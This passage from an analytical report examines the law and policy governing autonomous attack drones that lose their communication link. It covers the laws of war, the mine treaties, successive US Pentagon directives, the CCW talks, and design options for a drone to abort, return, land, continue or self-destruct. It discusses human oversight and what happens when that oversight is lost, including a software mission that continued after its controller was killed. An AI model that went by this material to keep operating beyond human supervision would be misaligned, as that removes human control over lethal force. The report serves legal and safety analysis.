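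The hardest case is a weapon that waits a long time and then attacks a target that no person chose, of a type common in civilian life. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia seems to have come close to this if, as investigators believe, it was searching for propane tanks.

Military lawyers already face a similar problem with "emerging targets", which appear suddenly and leave little time for checks. Every target is of this kind for a drone that searches on its own. Quéguiner accepts that attackers may assess emerging targets quickly against criteria set in advance, as long as they can still take practical precautions. He cites Human Rights Watch's finding that in the 2003 war in Iraq, estimates of civilian harm worked rather well for planned targets but not for emerging ones, where rushed assessments often led to disproportionate bombing.

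It is also unsettled when such an attack begins. If it begins at launch, the commander has to judge the attack before the target is known. If it begins when the software selects an object, the law requires verification at a moment when no human is present.

Suppose ten enemy vehicles in a search area match the target type. Nine stand in open fields, and one is parked beside a clinic with 20 people inside, all of whom would die if that vehicle were struck. If the drone is equally likely to choose any of the ten, the expected number of civilian deaths is two. A commander who treats the launch as a single attack might call that proportionate, but a person choosing the target would never pick the vehicle beside the clinic. The protocol does not explicitly say whether a commander should average the harm across possible targets or judge each possible strike separately, but averaging lets an attacker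 hide an unlawful strike among nine lawful ones. A safer rule is to launch only if every target the software is reasonably likely to select would be lawful to strike. The commander can often meet that rule by drawing the search area to exclude the clinic.

### Mines and torpedoes

States have already written rules for weapons that leave their user's control. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 covered torpedoes and sea mines that explode on contact. Nearly ninety years later, Amended Protocol II set numerical requirements for anti-personnel mines that artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter from a distance.

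| Weapon | When it must stop being dangerous | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Unanchored contact mine at sea | Within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it | No figure |
| Anchored contact mine at sea | As soon as it breaks loose from its mooring | No figure |
| Torpedo | Once it has missed its mark | No figure |
| Remotely delivered anti-personnel mine: self-destruction | Within 30 days | 1 in 10 |
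| The same mine: self-destruction plus back-up self-deactivation | By 120 days | 1 in 1,000 |

Self-destruction means that a mechanism destroys the mine. Self-deactivation means that an essential part, such as a battery, runs out and leaves the mine unable to work. If a force scatters 1,000 of these mines, no more than 100 may survive the first 30 days, and self-deactivation, as a back-up, must ensure that no more than one still functions as a mine after 120 days. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and sets no figures.

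These rules are useful precedents because they build the limit into the weapon and do not assume that anyone can send it a message. The time limit for an unanchored mine starts when control ends, which closely matches a lost link. By analogy with the torpedo rule, a drone that has missed, or has found no permitted target in the allotted time, should become harmless. Amended Protocol II also shows that states can agree on a tolerable failure rate and write it into a treaty, although no treaty sets a comparable figure for drones.

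The analogy does not hold for movement. A mine drifting at two knots travels less than 4 kilometres in an hour, while a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour could search a whole town. An hour is therefore far too long for most small drones, whose batteries would often be empty by then anyway. A flat battery will end the search without making the warhead safe. The drone also has to come down somewhere, possibly on a roof, whereas a mine can sink or stop working where it lies.

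A contact fuse cannot distinguish a warship from a ferry, but object-recognition software can make some distinctions of this kind, so a drone might be acceptable where a mine would not. But a timer limits only how long a weapon is dangerous, and most of the legal difficulty with drones concerns what they hit in the first twenty minutes. Time limits did not settle the argument about anti-personnel mines either, and most states later joined the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans them outright.

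A few drones might come under the mine rules directly. Amended Protocol II defines a mine as a munition placed on or near the ground and designed to explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. A drone that lands beside a road and is set to explode when a vehicle passes, with no operator involved, arguably meets this definition.

### How much judgement can people exercise in advance?

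In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it called for limits on the types of target, how long and over what area the weapons operate, and the situations in which forces use them. It would generally allow these weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, and only in places without civilians.

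These limits allow a commander to forecast civilian harm. A commander can make a reasonable estimate for a drone that may attack only self-propelled guns, on one stretch of abandoned road, for the next ten minutes, but not for one that may strike any lorry in a province before nightfall. According to Shephard Media's *Legal experts and diplomats urge tighter rules to rein in ‘killer robots’*, forces have mostly used autonomous weapons in roughly this limited way, against defined military targets, for short periods and away from cities. The Zaporizhzhia case suggests that this practice may not last.

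*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) summarises the ICRC as also wanting effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation. Taken literally, this would rule out any autonomous weapon that is out of contact. A built-in timer can deactivate the weapon but does not provide human supervision.

Jensen rejects the idea that existing law requires human judgement at the moment of selecting a target. He reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis, and argues that either a person or a machine may carry it out as long as the result complies with the law. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control can help to implement the law but should not be an end in itself. The British government argued similarly that year that control comes from safeguards throughout a weapon's life, and that direct human involvement in every action may not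 be practical. Greece and Germany, by contrast, held that the law requires some degree of human control over selecting and attacking targets.

Merel Ekelhof's example of a fighter pilot in bad weather, which Jensen uses, supports the case for relying on earlier judgement. The pilot cannot see the target and has not reviewed the intelligence. A targeting team, including a lawyer, has approved the strike, and the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the weapon. Many people share control, most of them far away. This is a fair description of modern air attacks, but the team in the example approved a particular target, and the pilot can turn back if headquarters radios that civilians have arrived. When a drone picks its own target without a link, no one has approved that particular target and headquarters cannot call the drone back.

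The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Jensen insists that states may not field an autonomous weapon that cannot apply distinction and proportionality and cancel an attack when necessary. Published accounts of combat describe no software that can do all this in a busy town. Until they do, his standard also restricts drones without a link to places where the limits set before launch have already settled most of these matters.

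Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes a way to record such judgement. She borrows the idea of the advance care directive, in which patients set out which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. An "advance control directive" would govern an autonomous system during a period when nobody can intervene. Commanders would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, using simulations to slow down fast events and speed up slow ones until people could follow them. The directive would describe:

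- what the system can do and where it is vulnerable;
- the terrain, weather and missions it is approved for;
- the legal obligations that apply, and the commander's aims and tolerance of risk;
- who answers for which functions;
- safety procedures, and how to recover a damaged system;
- what the system records for review afterwards.

The system would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive, act only within the directive's terms, and hand over its record once contact resumed.

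Devitt acknowledges the weakness of her model. Plenty of evidence shows that medical directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness develops in ways the patient did not foresee, and she warns that military planners should take this seriously. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not reconsider the agreement. That helps with obedience, but the main difficulty in the medical case was foresight, and war is hardly more predictable than illness.

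Unlike a patient, who accepts risks to their own body, a commander who signs a control directive mostly puts other people at risk. Devitt answers that commanders face legal responsibility and lasting moral injury if things go wrong. That gives them a reason to be careful, but the civilians in the search area still have no say.

The proposal also seems better suited to an underwater vehicle on a long patrol than to crews who launch dozens of cheap drones a day, because a team of lawyers and simulation experts could not deliberate over each flight. To be workable for those crews, it would probably need a directive for each drone model and software version, with the crew filling in the target type, area and time within fixed bounds. Devitt offers a method of justifying and scrutinising a deployment, but she does not set those bounds or determine which deployments are lawful.

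Aviation law provides a separate argument for staying in contact. In her working paper *Autonomous Military Aircraft and the Importance of Communication*, Massingham (2020) notes that most international civil aviation rules do not apply to military aircraft, but that key rules protecting civil aircraft do. She identifies communication requirements that these rules create for autonomous military aircraft flying alongside civil aviation, in peace and in war. The argument is strongest where airliners and military drones share the sky, and much weaker over a front line that has been closed to civil traffic for years. It could become important again if a drone without a link strays into a neighbouring country, because nobody can warn it about an approaching aircraft or tell air traffic controllers where it is going.

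### Reviewing the weapon and answering for its use

Article 36 of the protocol requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The ICRC published a guide to these reviews in 2006. A review can approve a weapon for only some uses, for example against warships at sea but not against vehicles in a town. Jensen relies on this process for much of the protection of civilians, but acknowledges that states do not always follow it strictly. States have no general duty to publish their reviews, so outsiders usually cannot tell what the reviewers tested.

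Reviewers of a drone that may lose contact need to know what it does after the signal fails and how often that goes wrong, because jamming is a normal condition of its use. A review of its performance with a good link would not show this. The Lieber Institute, writing about uncrewed aircraft that accompany fighter jets, argues that operators can fulfil the duty to cancel an attack only if they can reliably override the aircraft. It calls for guarantees on how quickly an override takes effect under jamming, and for trials with decoys and civilians in the scene.

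It also calls for a new review after major software updates, new training data or unexpected behaviour in the field. These reviews matter a great deal for cheap drones, because approving the airframe and warhead would reveal little about which objects the drone attacks.

The long-standing doctrine of command responsibility, as set out in Additional Protocol I, holds superiors responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take feasible measures to stop it. A drone is not a subordinate in this sense because it cannot commit a breach. The people who approved, programmed and launched it are answerable for their own decisions. Liivoja and colleagues, quoted by Devitt, argue that a device can remain under command even when far from its operator in time and place, provided that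 an identifiable person directs its activities and is accountable for them.

Criminal liability is harder to establish. For the most serious violations, a prosecutor generally has to prove intent or knowledge, and a crew that trusted an approved drone may have had neither. But a commander who has learned from one strike that the software does not steer round buildings knows the risk of launching into a similar street. Laura Dickinson, cited by Jensen, argues for administrative measures, such as inquiries, sanctions against individuals and changes to procedure, in cases that criminal law does not reach. The state remains responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime, and under Article 91 of the protocol it may have to pay compensation.

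## What rules have governments written for a lost link?

The law of war sets general duties and leaves each government to turn them into instructions for the people who design, buy and fly weapons. Some of the most detailed public instructions are in US Directive 3000.09, which also supplied this report's definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's leaders issued it as an order to their own forces and offices, and later leaders can rewrite it without asking Congress. The first version, from 2012, contained a rule for lost communications, but the 2023 version does not. President Trump ordered another rewrite in June 2026.

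### The rule of 2012

Under the Department of Defense's November 2012 directive, semi-autonomous weapons could go through the ordinary purchasing process without special approval. Those on board an unmanned platform, or integrated with one, also had to be designed so that, if communications were degraded or lost, they would not select and engage any target or target group that an authorised operator had not already selected.

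Suppose an operator marks a truck and jamming then cuts the link. Under this rule the drone may still hit the truck, but if the truck disappears into a tunnel, the drone may not pick another one. The rule also covers a link that only partly works, for example when commands get through but the video has frozen. It is a requirement on the weapon's design, so an army could not satisfy it just by ordering crews to be careful.

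However, the rule did not require the drone to break off, fly home or land, and it did not protect a bystander who walked up to the truck after the link failed. The wording also suits a missile under the wing of a large uncrewed aircraft better than a loitering munition, in which the aircraft and the weapon are the same object. A warhead built into a drone is presumably "integrated with" an unmanned platform, but the text does not make this clear.

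The rule also allowed exceptions. Another paragraph let developers ask three senior officials to approve weapons outside the ordinary categories, explicitly including semi-autonomous ones. The officials could therefore have approved a drone that chose new targets after losing contact.

### What the 2023 version kept

The 2023 directive omits the sentence about lost communications, but its definitions have most of the same effect. The Department of Defense exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if its makers do not intend it to function autonomously in any mode. A drone programmed to hunt for targets on its own once jammed has an autonomous mode, so its makers need senior approval, much as they would have under the old text.

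The deletion therefore changed less than it might seem to, but it did shift the test from what the weapon would do to what its makers intend. If a tracker switched from the marked truck to a bus after losing its link, a critic could say under the 2012 rule that the design broke the directive. The 2023 text treats the switch as an "unintended engagement", and designers have to reduce the probability of such events to an acceptable level. The directive lists degraded communications, jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. It adds that minimising failure does not mean getting the risk as low as possible by never engaging targets.

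The semi-autonomous category is also wider than the phrase "selected by an operator" suggests, because it includes homing munitions that lock on only after launch. They qualify only if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the selected targets when it switches on. Such a weapon counts as semi-autonomous because of the crew's timing and aim, even though its software may be unable to tell the selected tank from any other.

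In Tan's example of how this can go wrong, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it, even within the area to which they were sent. Tan thinks such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgement. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres away after 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in an area of more than 300 square kilometres, along with any others that were already there. With a working link, the operator could look at the new scene and select targets again. Without one, the drones either give up or treat any tanks nearby as the original formation, which replaces a specific group with a class of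 targets.

Some weapons count as semi-autonomous only because of how their users choose to run them. Tan's example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, which can find and track targets and coordinate with other drones. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Jamming the link stops an attack that needs the operator's consent, but not one that goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it.

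The directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, and it gives wire-guided ones as an example. It therefore probably doesn't cover a fibre-optic drone that a pilot flies until impact. It also excludes mines, which could matter for drones that land and wait for a passing vehicle.

### Time, area and ending an attack

The 2023 directive comes closest to a lost-link rule in a clause that covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires testing, training and doctrine to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame, geographic area and other relevant constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do this must terminate the engagement or obtain more input from an operator before continuing.

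The 2012 version mentioned only time. It also allowed a weapon to "seek" operator input, where the newer text requires it to "obtain" that input. A drone that transmits a request into heavy jamming has sought input even if no reply arrives. Under the newer text, a drone that has lost its link must terminate the engagement because it cannot obtain input.

Losing the link does not itself trigger the clause. If a drone has permission to search 4 kilometres of road for 20 minutes and its link fails after three, it may keep searching for the other 17 minutes and attack what it finds, as long as it stays within its limits. The time limit is easier to enforce than the area limit, because a timer needs no outside signal, while a drone receiving false satellite positions may leave the road without detecting the error. The directive requires confidence that weapons work against an enemy taking realistic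 countermeasures, so designers have to account for such spoofing.

The directive sets no maximum for either limit. A commander who intends a drone to search half a province for six hours would comply with this clause, though probably not with the law of war. The mine protocol, by contrast, sets figures for both days and failure rates. The directive also does not specify what "terminate" involves once the attack is over, so the military services and manufacturers decide whether the drone flies home, lands, destroys itself or crashes.

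A separate passage adopts the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. One of them, "governable", calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. It does not specify who must do this. An operator can do it while the link works, but once the link is lost, the drone's own software has to detect the problem. If its classifier has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier with high confidence, the software has no obvious signal that anything is wrong.

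### Safety and tampering in one clause

The directive requires designers to provide appropriate "system safety, anti-tamper mechanisms, and cybersecurity", with protection that matches the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or interference by unauthorised parties. The 2012 version also covered safety and tampering together, but used the older term "information assurance" for cybersecurity.

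The directive treats tampering as partly a safety problem, which makes sense for a drone that may fall into enemy hands. Someone who extracts a command key from one drone might use it to interfere with others, and someone who can alter the authorisation limits can change what the weapon attacks.

The clause is less useful for protecting secrets. It ties protection to the damage that an accident or interference could do, and an enemy who copies the model weights from a wreck and only studies them causes neither. A separate Pentagon instruction on protecting technology addresses such losses, and the 2023 directive cites it, though the 2012 version did not. Neither version of the directive mentions encryption at rest, zeroisation or model weights. The word "appropriate" also gives programme offices a lot of discretion, and they might decide that very little protection is appropriate for a drone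 that costs a few hundred dollars.

### What the directive leaves open for autonomous weapons

The 2012 rule never applied to weapons classed as fully autonomous, since they are designed to select targets without an operator. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive neither bans such weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", a phrase Pentagon policy did not use. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tan notes that this phrase has no agreed definition, and that American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

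Nothing in the directive obliges an autonomous weapon to have a link. A drone like the one at Zaporizhzhia, with no antenna at all, could in principle go through the American process. Three senior officials would have to approve it before formal development and three again before fielding, with the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff taking part both times. They check, among other things:

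- that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement when they plan and use the weapon;
- that it keeps to its limits on time and area or ends the engagement;
- that its design and intended use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- that safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures reduce the probability and consequences of failure;
- that testers have examined it under realistic conditions, including enemy action;
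- that lawyers have reviewed it.

No item on the list specifically covers what the weapon does when it loses contact. Reviewers should still reach that question for a weapon that normally has a link, because the directive treats degraded communications as a cause of failure. A weapon built without a radio never has a link, so the lack of one isn't a failure and doesn't prompt reviewers to consider the question.

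Before the system is fielded, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A correction helps the next launch but cannot reach a drone that is already out of contact. The officials must review the weapon again if changes to its algorithms, targets or operating environment take it outside its earlier approval, or if the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. Countermeasures could change often on a front line full of jammers.

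The main exemptions from the senior review are for operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or uncrewed vehicles, and that attack only equipment, not people. A base's interceptors can be some distance away and connected to it by a network, so the link matters. The directive's definition of these systems requires that operators can step in even "in the event of a weapon system failure". The directive also counts jamming as a cause of failure, so an interceptor that can only be stopped over a jammable radio arguably does not meet the definition. It is unclear whether the Pentagon reads the definitions together in this way.

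The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version excluded the legal review from that waiver. The 2023 paragraph has no such exception, but another part of the directive, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the military services to carry out legal reviews.

It is hard to tell how the process has worked in practice. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a defence news site, that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. That could mean that nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough, or that officials had waived the requirement. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon after the 2023 revision. Tan found no reports that the United States has deployed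 an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no direct official statement that it has not. The review is demanding, but it is weak evidence of restraint because no approvals or rejections have been made public.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The Pentagon's 90-day deadline under the White House memorandum NSPM-11 passed on 3 September. The Pentagon must also review the directive every year after that. The Washington Post reported that no new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the Post's investigation. No report of one had surfaced by early December either. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the text without publishing it, so what changed, if anything, is unknown.

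The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone while it is out of contact. If the Pentagon copied this definition into the directive and applied it throughout a flight, weapons without a link would not meet it. The Pentagon is more likely to accept control before and between launches as enough, because the memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI.

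The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer's remote off switch would be hard to reconcile with this requirement, but it leaves room for a stop command held by the military. The requirement reflects a real problem, since adversaries have reason to attack any channel that can deactivate a weapon. The memorandum provides for a classified annex, so the public may not see all the resulting rules.

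In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revision of American targeting doctrine that moves towards more autonomy. Bloomberg obtained the document. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the doctrine envisages AI that starts actions while humans monitor them, and that it says the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. Humans need a link to monitor the AI, so if the link fails, the system becomes completely autonomous. The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. This is the department's account of its current practice, which the 2023 directive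 does not guarantee.

Congress might write some of the rules into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would put the existing review process into statute and require autonomous weapons to:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include ways to intervene or terminate;
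- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets.

The draft would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Its wording is stronger than the directive's, but most of its requirements depend on contact. For example, a fail-safe that hands control to a person does not work if no one can reach the drone. A strict reading of the draft would rule out weapons with no link, while a looser one would accept supervision up to launch as enough. The committee's instruction to "maximize uses" of these technologies favours the looser reading. For a drone without a link, the most workable requirement would be record-keeping, provided that someone recovers the drone.

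The draft would have the Pentagon's independent testing office check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the administration asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds the same year. The draft is also far from becoming law. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July to protest the war with Iran, and it had not advanced when Congress left for the November elections, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*.

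### The talks in Geneva

CCW member states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and since 2017 they have done so mainly in a group of government experts. In its 2023 report, the group called on states to limit, when necessary, the types of targets a system can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The same kinds of limit matter for a drone out of contact. But the report is not a treaty, and the words "when necessary" let each state decide when to apply the limits.

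The group's 2026 session ended on 4 September. Three people familiar with the closed meetings told The Washington Post that American and Russian diplomats removed several provisions from the draft within about 15 hours on the last day. According to RTVI, they removed requirements that systems work "predictably" and "reliably", a duty to take ethical considerations into account, and a provision that a person should check targets chosen by AI before a strike. Each of the two delegations brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other countries, and proposed changes faster than small delegations could follow. The organisers had switched off the UN's cameras and made civil society observers leave. The American and Russian foreign ministries and the UN did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

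The account rests on anonymous sources, so its details are somewhat uncertain, especially who proposed which cut. If the account is right, the provision on checking targets mattered most for lost links. A person cannot check a target that a drone finds while out of contact, so the provision would have limited such drones to targets chosen beforehand, much as the American rule of 2012 did for semi-autonomous weapons. The press accounts do not mention any wording on deactivation, duration or area, so it is unclear whether the limits of 2023 survived. The Post also noted that some of the deleted provisions resemble requirements in the Pentagon's own directive. The United States may thus have resisted internationally what it accepts at home, where it can rewrite or waive its own directive.

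The CCW's Review Conference followed in Geneva in November 2026. It set two years for developing an instrument but did not decide whether that instrument would be a binding protocol, like the one on mines, or a set of recommendations. The CCW works by consensus, so any member that objects strongly enough, including the United States or Russia, can block a binding text.

Supporters of binding rules mainly cite accountability and civilian harm. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same investigation, quotes Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, who warns that weak rules could let machines make life-and-death decisions without human control, leading to more civilian casualties and less responsibility. Richard Lennane of the ICRC says that global treaties can change how forces use weapons, citing those on chemical and biological weapons and anti-personnel mines.

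The mine example is mixed evidence. Most states joined the Ottawa treaty, but the United States and Russia never did. After Russia invaded Ukraine, five European countries that border Russia decided to leave the treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could still influence manufacturers and allies, but it would do little to protect people living near the front line in a war like the one in Ukraine.

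Opponents of new rules doubt that they are needed or that rivals would obey them. The United States and Russia have long argued that existing law already covers these weapons. American officials also cite competition. NSPM-11 says rivals use autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, and the new targeting doctrine gives their progress as a reason fully autonomous systems may become necessary. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejects any "globalist" scheme to control AI. Tan thinks disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon is one of the main reasons the talks have produced so little.

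The argument that existing law is enough is weakest for lost links, because a designer cannot work out from the general duty to cancel an attack whether a drone should turn back, land or continue after the signal fails. A specific rule could settle that without agreement on every philosophical question about human control. The competitive argument against such a rule is harder to answer, because requiring drones to turn back when jammed gives the enemy an incentive to jam them. But that argument has much less force against limits on time and area, which still let a jammed drone attack within bounds its commander chose.

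### Other official commitments

Other public policies mostly address how to stop a misbehaving system, with little on what happens when the stop command cannot reach it. One example is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. The declaration, which is not legally binding, calls for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to respond by disengaging or deactivating the system. The wording closely follows the Pentagon's "governable" principle, and NATO adopted a very similar principle in 2021. None of the three specifies whether the ability to disengage or deactivate a system must work without a link.

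The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate" human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can be either real-time supervision or limits that people set in advance on the system's operation. When the link fails, only the advance limits remain. The policy is more explicit than most about how people can control a weapon they cannot reach, but it sets no minimum for those limits.

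| Text | If the link is lost | Limits and stopping | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2012 | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not choose new targets | Time limit; end the engagement or seek operator input | Replaced in 2023 |
| US directive, 2023 | No specific rule; a weapon designed to choose new targets needs senior review | Time and area limits; end the engagement or obtain operator input | Order to US forces; update due September 2026, none reported |
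| US Senate committee draft, 2026 | No specific rule reported | Means to intervene or terminate; fail-safes for manual control | Not law |
| British policy, 2022 | No specific rule | Advance limits can count as human involvement | National policy |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No specific rule | Ability to disengage or deactivate | Not legally binding |
| CCW draft, September 2026 | Human check of AI-chosen targets reportedly removed | Not reported | Advisory; legal force of a later instrument open |

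## What should a weapon do when its link fails?

Military rules mostly leave fallback behaviour to designers, but aviation rules are more specific, because an aircraft out of contact may share the sky with airliners. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, guidance for air traffic controllers from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, lists the minimum contents of a lost-link procedure: the route, altitudes and orbit points the aircraft will use, how people will communicate, and where the flight will end if recovery is not feasible. If nobody can restore the link, the FAA requires flight termination, a deliberate end to the flight. *System Considerations*, a US Navy training text, calls for automatic recovery in all cases so that everyone else in the air can predict what the aircraft will do.

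Lost-link procedures do not always work. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) describes an unmanned US Navy helicopter that flew on for 30 minutes after a software fault cut its connection to its pilots. In another case, Army pilots lost control of a hand-held drone over Columbus, Georgia. They told air traffic controllers that it was heading south-west and would run out of fuel in 40 minutes.

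A drone's software first has to detect that the link has failed, usually by counting the seconds since the ground station's last regular "heartbeat" message. In a small-drone design from *DesCert* (2022), a research project on certifying software, the link counts as lost after three seconds without a heartbeat. The drone then flies to a preset rally point and circles there for five seconds while it tries to reconnect. If it can't, it returns to its launch point. After three episodes of bad communications, it returns there even if it reconnects. If the drone loses GPS, it follows a different sequence and eventually lands at the last waypoint it completed.

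*Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) also describes a drone whose response depends on the type of failure. The drone hovers if the loss of communication is temporary and returns to base if it is permanent. If it can no longer navigate but can still control its path, it makes an emergency landing. If an emergency landing is unsafe, it stops its engines and opens a parachute.

These designs assume an unarmed aircraft with enough battery to get home, and no enemy trying to exploit its behaviour. A small one-way attack drone usually meets none of these conditions.

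### Abort, return, wait or land

Aborting means breaking off the attack, and disarming means returning the warhead to a state in which it should not explode. This protects people at the target, including civilians who arrived after the operator last looked, but it may leave the soldiers who asked for the strike under fire. The aircraft is also still in the air, so designers have to combine an abort with some other behaviour.

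Manufacturers often advertise abort features, but many of these need the link. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists a "wave-off" capability for the Harop, Hero-120, Kargu-2 and Spike Firefly, among others. The maker of Fire Shadow, a cancelled British munition, said an operator could divert it at the last moment if non-combatants appeared.

The Harpy can abort an attack without a link. If the enemy radar it is attacking switches off, it resumes loitering. But it would not abort because a civilian walked up to an active radar. The Rotem L, a small Israeli quadcopter, can reportedly fly back for reuse if it receives no authorisation to attack. For a weapon that needs permission over a jammable link, the safest default is not to attack unless that permission arrives.

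A cheap drone may be unable to make its fuse safe again after arming. Teledyne FLIR, which makes the recoverable Rogue 1, argues that reusable munitions save money and training time, according to Shephard's *Teledyne FLIR white paper provides guidance on reusable loitering munitions* (2025). A company official told Shephard that others in the industry were very interested in how Teledyne FLIR had persuaded safety boards to let it arm, disarm and recover the weapon. Their interest suggests that such approval is hard to get, though this is the manufacturer's account.

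Returning saves the drone and keeps it out of enemy hands, but it endangers people along the route and, if the warhead is still armed, the crew recovering it. Lamprecht's draft operating manual, *Link Loss (LTE)*, warns that even an unarmed delivery drone may cause significant harm to people or property during an automated return because no pilot is in control. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* reports that online discussions most often blamed the return-to-home setting for drones that flew away. Forum posts are weak evidence of how often this happens, but the failure is plausible because a drone with the wrong home position will fly to the wrong place.

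A drone also needs navigation and battery power to return. Without wind, a drone with 20 minutes of battery can get back only if the link fails in the first 10. When crews use a one-way drone's full range, it can no longer return after the halfway point.

Waiting suits a short interruption, such as when a drone passes behind a hill. A quadcopter waits by hovering and a fixed-wing drone by circling, which preserves the aircraft and leaves it able to attack later. TacLink C2, a vendor of drone software, notes that hovering gives the pilot time to find a better signal but drains the battery, and that most drones descend wherever they are once it is drained. At the front, a hovering drone is also easy to shoot down. A one-way drone near the end of its range may have only seconds to wait.

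Landing immediately prevents a long uncontrolled flight, but stopping can be dangerous too. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines remotely driven cars that brake when their connection fails. The car behind may run into them, and nobody can steer them out of the way. An armed drone that lands leaves unexploded munitions on the ground, and an enemy who finds it can examine its memory. In July 2025, a Russian-made Gerbera drone carrying about two kilograms of explosives came down on a military training ground in Lithuania, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). Many fixed-wing munitions take off from a catapult or tube and have no wheels or parachute, so they can land only by crashing.

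### Continue or self-destruct

A drone that loses its link can continue attacking a target an operator has already chosen, but only if it has target-lock software or some other way to reach the target unaided. This protects the mission, and jamming alone will not stop the attack, but it endangers anyone who has arrived since the operator last saw the target.

A weapon that keeps searching after its link fails endangers more people, because no person has looked at the particular object it will attack. Some weapons normally operate this way. *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, notes that only camera-guided loitering munitions need a data link. A weapon that homes in on radar signals may have no link at all.

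Continuing is also easy to build, because software with a stored mission can carry on without contact. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) tested this with civil drone-control software by killing the controlling program in the middle of a survey. The server running the flight had no controller attached for 243 seconds, and in that time the mission reached four more of its planned steps. This is convenient for a survey, but if the mission is an attack, one of the remaining steps could be a strike.

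Self-destruction stops a drone from straying further or becoming an unexploded bomb on the ground, and keeps anyone who finds it from learning its secrets, but it endangers people underneath. A small attack drone already carries the explosive, but it may have no reliable way to detect whether the ground below is clear. If the self-destruct fails, it leaves a damaged live warhead. Ending the flight in an area chosen beforehand is safer, but the drone can get there only if it has enough power and its estimate of its position is roughly right. The Harpy NG, a later version of the Harpy, can be programmed to ditch in a designated area if it does not find its target, or to attack a secondary target instead.

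### The moment of failure

If the link fails before anyone has chosen a target, a semi-autonomous drone has no human decision to carry out, so it should not attack. It can wait briefly if it has enough battery, then return home or end its flight somewhere safe. An autonomous weapon may keep searching within its authorisation limits.

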